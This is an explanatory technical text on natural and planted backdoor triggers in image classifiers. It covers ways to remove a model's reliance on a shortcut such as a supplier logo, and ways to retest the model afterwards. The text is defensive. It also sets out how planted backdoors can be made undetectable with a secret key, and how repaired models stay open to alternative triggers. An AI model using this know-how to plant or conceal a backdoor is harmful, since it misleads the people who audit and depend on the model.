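*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the trainer of certain networks can plant a backdoor that is practically undetectable even with access to the weights. Unlike a natural trigger, this backdoor has a secret key, and under the same assumptions nobody can exploit it efficiently without that key.

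Further training weakens many triggers without removing them. Yu and colleagues trained three models with planted colour patches for another five passes over a quarter of the original clean data. The detection rate fell from 98% to 72% for SAM and by less for the other two. Liu and colleagues compared natural and planted triggers in ten CIFAR-10 models, five with each kind. They trained the models further on correctly labelled pictures of the victim class, stamped with the triggers they had found. The average size of the smallest working trigger rose from 25.8 to 60.2 for natural triggers and from 19 to 97 for planted ones. Natural triggers thus seem harder to remove, though ten models are few and neither experiment used fresh data.

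Entries in the table are labeled "definition" if they follow from what the terms mean, "evidence" if they rest on experiments or observed cases, and "inference" if they are reasonable expectations that nobody has tested directly.

| | Natural trigger | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Arises without an attacker (definition). Causes include marks in the data, real class features and the architecture (evidence, though the shares are unknown) | An attacker altered the data, the training or the model (definition) |
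| Who knows of it | Possibly nobody for years, as with the PASCAL VOC copyright tag (evidence) | The attacker, from the start (definition) |
| Who can use it | Anyone who notices a visible mark or can search a similar model (evidence) | The attacker, and often anyone who recovers the trigger (evidence). Some designs require a secret key (mathematical proof) |
| Typical strength | Often weak for marks in the data, but about 88% on average for optimised patches on CIFAR-10 models (evidence) | Often above 90%, but 68% for jeans in relabelled photographs (evidence) |
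| Labels of marked training pictures | Mostly correct in the known cases (evidence). An optimised trigger may not appear in any training picture (inference) | Wrong in dirty-label attacks and correct in clean-label attacks (definition) |
| After retraining from scratch on fresh data | Returns if the new data contain the same link, or if the cause is the architecture or the real appearance of the class (inference) | Disappears unless the attacker also reaches the new data or the training, though a similar natural trigger may remain (inference) |

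## Removing the dependence and checking that it is gone

If an insertion test shows that the marketplace's model relies on the agency's logo, the marketplace can try to fix this without knowing whether somebody planted the logo. If it has the training pictures, it can remove the logo or balance how often it appears in each class, then train again. If it runs the training, it can also change how much each picture counts in training. If it has only the finished model, it has to repair that model or stop using it.

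### Changing the training pictures

Cropping works if the logo sits in a margin that never contains part of the product. The marketplace has to crop every class the same way. If it removed the lower edge only from pictures with the logo, the model could learn to recognise their unusual shape. A grey box over the logo has the same problem unless every picture gets one, because it marks the same 300 kettles.

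Painting the logo out with plausible background is less conspicuous, but a model trained on the edited images may not learn to ignore the logo. This may be why inserted patches still changed many diagnoses after Nauta and colleagues retrained their skin lesion classifier on images with the patches painted out.

Deleting the 300 kettle pictures with the logo requires no editing, but it removes 30% of the class, perhaps including most of its views from above. Adding 2,000 kettle pictures from other suppliers, all without the logo, would lower the share of kettle pictures that have it from 30% to 10%, but 300 of the 309 pictures with the logo would still show kettles. Adding pictures of toasters and irons from the original agency would weaken the link between the logo and kettles much more. Pictures from new suppliers may also contain other marks, so the auditor has to screen the enlarged dataset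 again.

If classes differ in their traces of compression or resizing, the remedy is to give them all the same format and similar sizes. Grommelt and colleagues did this partly by dropping photographs that didn't match. If the marketplace keeps all its sources, it has to reduce every picture to the quality of the worst one, which may destroy detail that the model needs.

### Adding the mark to every class

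The marketplace can also keep the logo but make it uninformative. Its nine other classes contain 9,000 pictures, nine of them with the logo. If the marketplace stamps the logo on another 2,691 of these, so that every class has 300 pictures with the logo, a picture with the logo is no more likely to show a kettle than any other picture. The stamped logos must match the agency's, including their compression, or the model may learn to tell them apart.

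Li and colleagues tried to remove an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50's dependence on watermarks by laying watermarks over randomly chosen training pictures and retraining only the last layer. The loss of accuracy on watermarked test pictures shrank from 25.40 to 5.78 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed (76.39% before, 76.32% after). The dependence weakened but didn't disappear. The watermark still raised accuracy on cartons by 14 points, compared with 30 before, though with only 50 carton pictures that is seven pictures instead of fifteen.

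Adding a few counterexamples probably won't remove the dependence. In simulations, *Peel, Don't Whack* found that a linear model kept some weight on a shortcut when only half of the training pictures went through the randomising edit. The paper recommends editing every picture, which for the marketplace means deciding at random for each picture whether it has the logo.

The edit must also leave the object unchanged. This is easy with a small logo but harder with a background, because an image generator may alter the object too. The paper tested the effect of such errors on bird photographs by swapping in a bird of the wrong class in 5% of the edits while keeping the old label. This lowered the accuracy of a model trained with edited backgrounds from 93.4% to 63.4% on its worst group of test pictures. Only 14 to 43% of the automatically generated edits that passed an automatic check had actually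 changed the type of background. Somebody should therefore look at a random sample of edits before training.

### Giving some pictures more weight

Reweighting leaves the pictures unchanged but changes how much each one contributes to the loss. For the logo to be as common among other products as among kettles, each of the nine pictures of other products with the logo would have to count as 300 pictures. The model could then reduce its loss by memorising those nine pictures instead of learning to ignore the logo. Reweighting works better when the dataset contains a reasonable number of exceptions.

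A common version, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), divides the pictures into groups such as "kettle with logo" and "toaster with logo" and gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. Somebody must first label whether each picture contains the logo. If the pictures also contain a second, unlabelled shortcut, the method can make matters worse.

Li and colleagues showed this with UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which a model has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture has a background and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object. Both conflict with the car in only 0.25% of the pictures. The table gives accuracy on test pictures with the same mix as the training data, then the change in percentage points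 when one or both cues conflict with the car:

| Method | Labels used in training | Accuracy, same mix | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Car only | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Car, background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Car, object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Car, background, object | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
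| Dropping pictures until groups are equal | Car, background, object | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced groups | Car, background, object | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
| Last-layer ensemble | Car only, but types of shortcut known | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

With background labels alone, group DRO reduced the background gap to about a quarter of its original size but more than doubled the object gap. Dropping pictures until the groups were the same size nearly eliminated both gaps, but accuracy fell to 71.1% because each group could keep only as many pictures as the smallest group had.

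Some methods guess the groups to avoid needing labels. Just Train Twice trains a first model briefly, then gives more weight to the pictures that model got wrong. When the first model trained for one pass through UrbanCars, the final model's background gap shrank to 8.1 points and its object gap grew to 13.3. With two passes, the background gap was 23.3 and the object gap 5.3. The first model's mistakes reveal different shortcuts at different times because it relies mostly on the background after one pass, but about as much on the object after two.

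### Why fixing one shortcut can expose another

Li and colleagues call this pattern a "Whac-A-Mole" game, in which mitigating one shortcut amplifies reliance on others. They also report it for ImageNet, with weaker evidence. Training with altered textures or backgrounds raised the carton watermark's effect from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three pictures. Training with watermarks widened the background gap from 5.19 to 5.34 points. Neither change means much by itself, so the main evidence is from UrbanCars, where the researchers built in the shortcuts.

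*Peel, Don't Whack* offers an explanation that doesn't require the model to rely more on the remaining shortcut. In its simplified linear model with two classes, each feature has a strength

s = ln[r / (1 − r)]

where r is how often the feature agrees with the label in training. The model adds the strengths of the features that point to the correct label and subtracts those that point to the wrong one. It is right if the total is above zero.

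Suppose a model classifies products as toasters or kettles. Shape matches the label 96% of the time, the presence or absence of the logo 98%, and the background 90%. Their strengths are 3.2, 3.9 and 2.2. A seller puts the logo on a toaster that stands in front of a typical toaster background. The total is 3.2 + 2.2 − 3.9 = 1.5, so the model still predicts "toaster". If the marketplace retrains the model not to use backgrounds, the total becomes 3.2 − 3.9 = −0.7, and the prediction changes to "kettle" because the background no longer offsets the logo, whose strength is unchanged.

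The repair still improves the worst case, a toaster with the logo in front of a typical kettle background, where the total rises from −2.9 to −0.7. But a seller who previously had to change both the logo and the background now has to change only the logo. If the marketplace had removed the logo's influence first, shape would have outweighed the background by 3.2 to 2.2, and no combination of the two shortcuts could have produced the wrong answer. It therefore makes sense to remove the strongest shortcut first, and a model can be safe from the known shortcuts before all of them are removed.

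Experiments with neural networks largely fit this account. The bird photographs had two shortcuts, the background and a watermark:

| Shortcuts randomised in training | Accuracy, only watermark conflicts | Accuracy, only background conflicts | Accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | not given | 93.4% |
| Watermark | not given | 86.2% | 85.8% |
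| Both | not given | not given | 98.2% |

Group DRO shows the same pattern on UrbanCars. When given background labels, it did worse on images where only the object conflicted with the car, but better where both the object and the background did. A harder test used pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts. Randomising four of them gave no protection against the other four, and lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only some of those other four conflicted with the label.

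The result confirms the trade-off but makes it less important, because a repair can still be worth doing even if it makes some groups worse. The guarantee that the worst group never gets worse holds only in the simplified model, although the worst group didn't get worse in the network experiments either. The paper is also a recent preprint by a single author.

### Methods for several known shortcuts

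Li and colleagues propose a last-layer ensemble, which for ImageNet has four last layers on top of the same features. One layer learns from unaltered pictures, and the other three learn from pictures with added watermarks, altered textures and altered backgrounds, respectively. A small classifier estimates which kind of picture the input is, and its estimates determine the weight of each layer's output. For a watermarked picture, the layer that learned from watermarked pictures should get the most weight.

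On ImageNet, the ensemble cut the watermark's effect on cartons from 30 to 10 points and the background gap from 5.19 to 3.82, with an accuracy of 76.25%. Choosing the right layer matters, since the watermark's effect on cartons was 36 points when the researchers averaged the four layers instead. The ensemble also worked on a vision transformer, where the effect on cartons fell from 24 to 6 points and accuracy stayed at 83.7%.

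Training one model on edits that cover every known shortcut can also work. With exact edits, *Peel, Don't Whack* raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0% to 94.1%, compared with 86.9% for the best method that used group labels. With edits from an image generator, it reached only 72.0%.

Both approaches require knowing the types of shortcut in advance. *MiMu* (2025) describes a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers. It aims to mitigate shortcut learning, not eliminate it, and says the effects of interactions between shortcuts are unknown. Recent work has therefore made good progress on shortcuts that an auditor can list and edit, but much less on others.

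### Repairing a finished model

Retraining only the last layer takes little compute, and it works if the earlier layers still represent the object well. On the bird photographs, *Peel, Don't Whack* used edited pictures to retrain only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet. This gave 95.7% accuracy in the worst group, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. For a network trained from scratch on cats and dogs with four strong shortcuts, retraining the last layer gave only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for full retraining. That network had hardly learned to recognise the animals, so its earlier layers provided few useful features for a new last layer.

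Another option is to suppress the internal direction that responds to the mark. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* estimates such a direction for planted triggers:

d = (average features with the trigger − average features without it) / length of the difference

An auditor could do the same with logo and control copies of the same pictures, then remove the excess along d from every new picture's features. For example, if ordinary pictures average 0.5 along d and a stamped picture scores 2.0, the auditor would subtract 1.5 × d. This needs no retraining, but it removes any legitimate evidence along the same direction. In one model with a planted trigger, moving ordinary pictures along d raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%. So the direction can control a prediction, but the experiment didn't test whether removing it repairs the model.

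Hardening doesn't require a known mark. The program searches for a trigger that works on the current model, stamps it on training pictures, trains the model to give them their correct labels, and searches again. Tao and colleagues hardened a CIFAR-10 model in two ways, once with patches and once with changes to features such as colour and texture. The table gives the success rates of natural triggers:

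| Type of trigger | Original model | Hardened with patches | Hardened with feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Patch whose look and place depend on the picture | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Pixel pattern generated for each picture | 21.02% | 9.56% | 13.04% |
| Composite, half of another picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour filter | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0% |
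| Generated "sunrise" style | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |

Hardening the model with patches made patch triggers much weaker and lowered accuracy by 2.03 percentage points, but a patch still worked on about a quarter of the pictures. The hardening weakened colour filters and the sunrise style much less. It had no effect on composites, but this matters less because a composite contains half of another picture, which can justify a different label. The marketplace would probably have to harden its model against both patches and feature changes, and these results don't show how much accuracy it would lose by doing so.

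In the 2022 preprint, Tao and colleagues claim that hardening "can remove" the vulnerabilities they studied. In the published version, they say only that it might do so "to some extent", which fits the figures better. It is also unclear from the description whether they searched each hardened model for new triggers. If they reused old ones, the remaining vulnerability could be greater than reported.

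### Why pruning does little

Fine-pruning, a defence against planted triggers, removes neurons that are nearly inactive on clean pictures and briefly trains the rest on clean data, because a planted trigger may use neurons the model doesn't need for ordinary pictures. Tao and colleagues applied it to clean CIFAR-10 models, keeping the loss of accuracy below 2%, and then searched the pruned models for new triggers. The new patches worked as well as those found before pruning. Feature triggers became slightly weaker, with a larger drop in one VGG19 model. Two other repair methods, ANP and NAD, gave similar results.

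As with STRIP, Tao and colleagues attribute the failure to natural triggers' use of normal features. A neuron that responds to antlers is active on ordinary pictures of deer, so pruning keeps it, and removing it would make deer harder to recognise. Pruning might remove a neuron that responds only to a logo, because the neuron could look unused if the clean pictures used for pruning don't contain that logo. The experiments didn't test this, because they used triggers from an optimiser instead of marks from the training data.

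### When the known trigger stops working

A repair can suppress one trigger and leave the model open to others. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* studied this in models with four kinds of planted trigger. On CIFAR-10, the NAD defence reduced the original triggers' success to 7 to 10%, about what chance would give. The researchers then altered each picture by at most 32 of 255 brightness steps per pixel, to move its features along the direction d and change its predicted label to the target class. These alternative triggers succeeded 63 to 85% of the time. After BAN, a newer defence, the original triggers succeeded 8 to 21% of the time and the alternatives 74 to 87%.

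This result concerns only planted triggers. It is also weaker than it looks, because the search alters each picture separately, as an ordinary adversarial attack does, and such attacks also work on clean models. The main experiments tested clean models only with the planted pattern, which scored near chance on them. To show that the high rates come from what remains of the backdoor, one would need to run the same search on clean models. Moving along d doesn't show this either, since d also points towards the target class.

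The practical advice still holds for natural triggers, and Tao and colleagues' results support it more directly. An auditor who tested their patch-hardened model only with patches would have missed the sunrise style's 73.28% success rate. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* similarly criticizes research on shortcuts because the usual tests mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts and don't show whether it uses meaningful features instead.

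### A retest procedure

The auditor should run the same tests on the model before and after the repair, using pictures that played no part in it. If the repair involved retraining, several training runs are better than one. The marketplace could proceed as follows:

1. Repeat the insertion test with the original logo and its matched control. Suppose the repaired model calls 8 of 1,000 logo copies kettles and 6 of the control copies, with 4 pictures in both groups. The excess is 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.7. The effect is now small, but the test can't show that it is zero.
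2. Try variants of the logo, including other sizes, positions, colours, opacities and wordings. A model that learned from stamped pictures may ignore only the exact version it saw.
3. Test the other known marks, separately and in combination, even if the repair had nothing to do with them. The auditor should record changes in the model's scores as well as its labels. In the experiment with eight shortcuts, a test that counted only changed labels found nothing in three of five runs, because the remaining shortcuts outvoted the one under test. A test based on scores found all eight.
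4. Run a fresh trigger search for every class, with the same size limits and number of pictures for both models. It should cover colour and texture changes as well as patches. If possible, the auditor should also search a model of the same design trained without the logo, to see how vulnerable such a model normally is.
5. Measure accuracy on kettles without the logo, and on toasters with it. A model that simply answers "kettle" less often would pass the insertion test but fail on real kettles.

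Overall accuracy can fall even when the repair works. In the experiment with cats, dogs and four shortcuts, the original model scored 99.2% on test pictures that had the same shortcuts, but 0% in its worst group. Using the animals alone, a model could reach only about 73%, and after full retraining the worst group reached 71%. The marketplace needs better pictures of kettles if its score falls in the same way.
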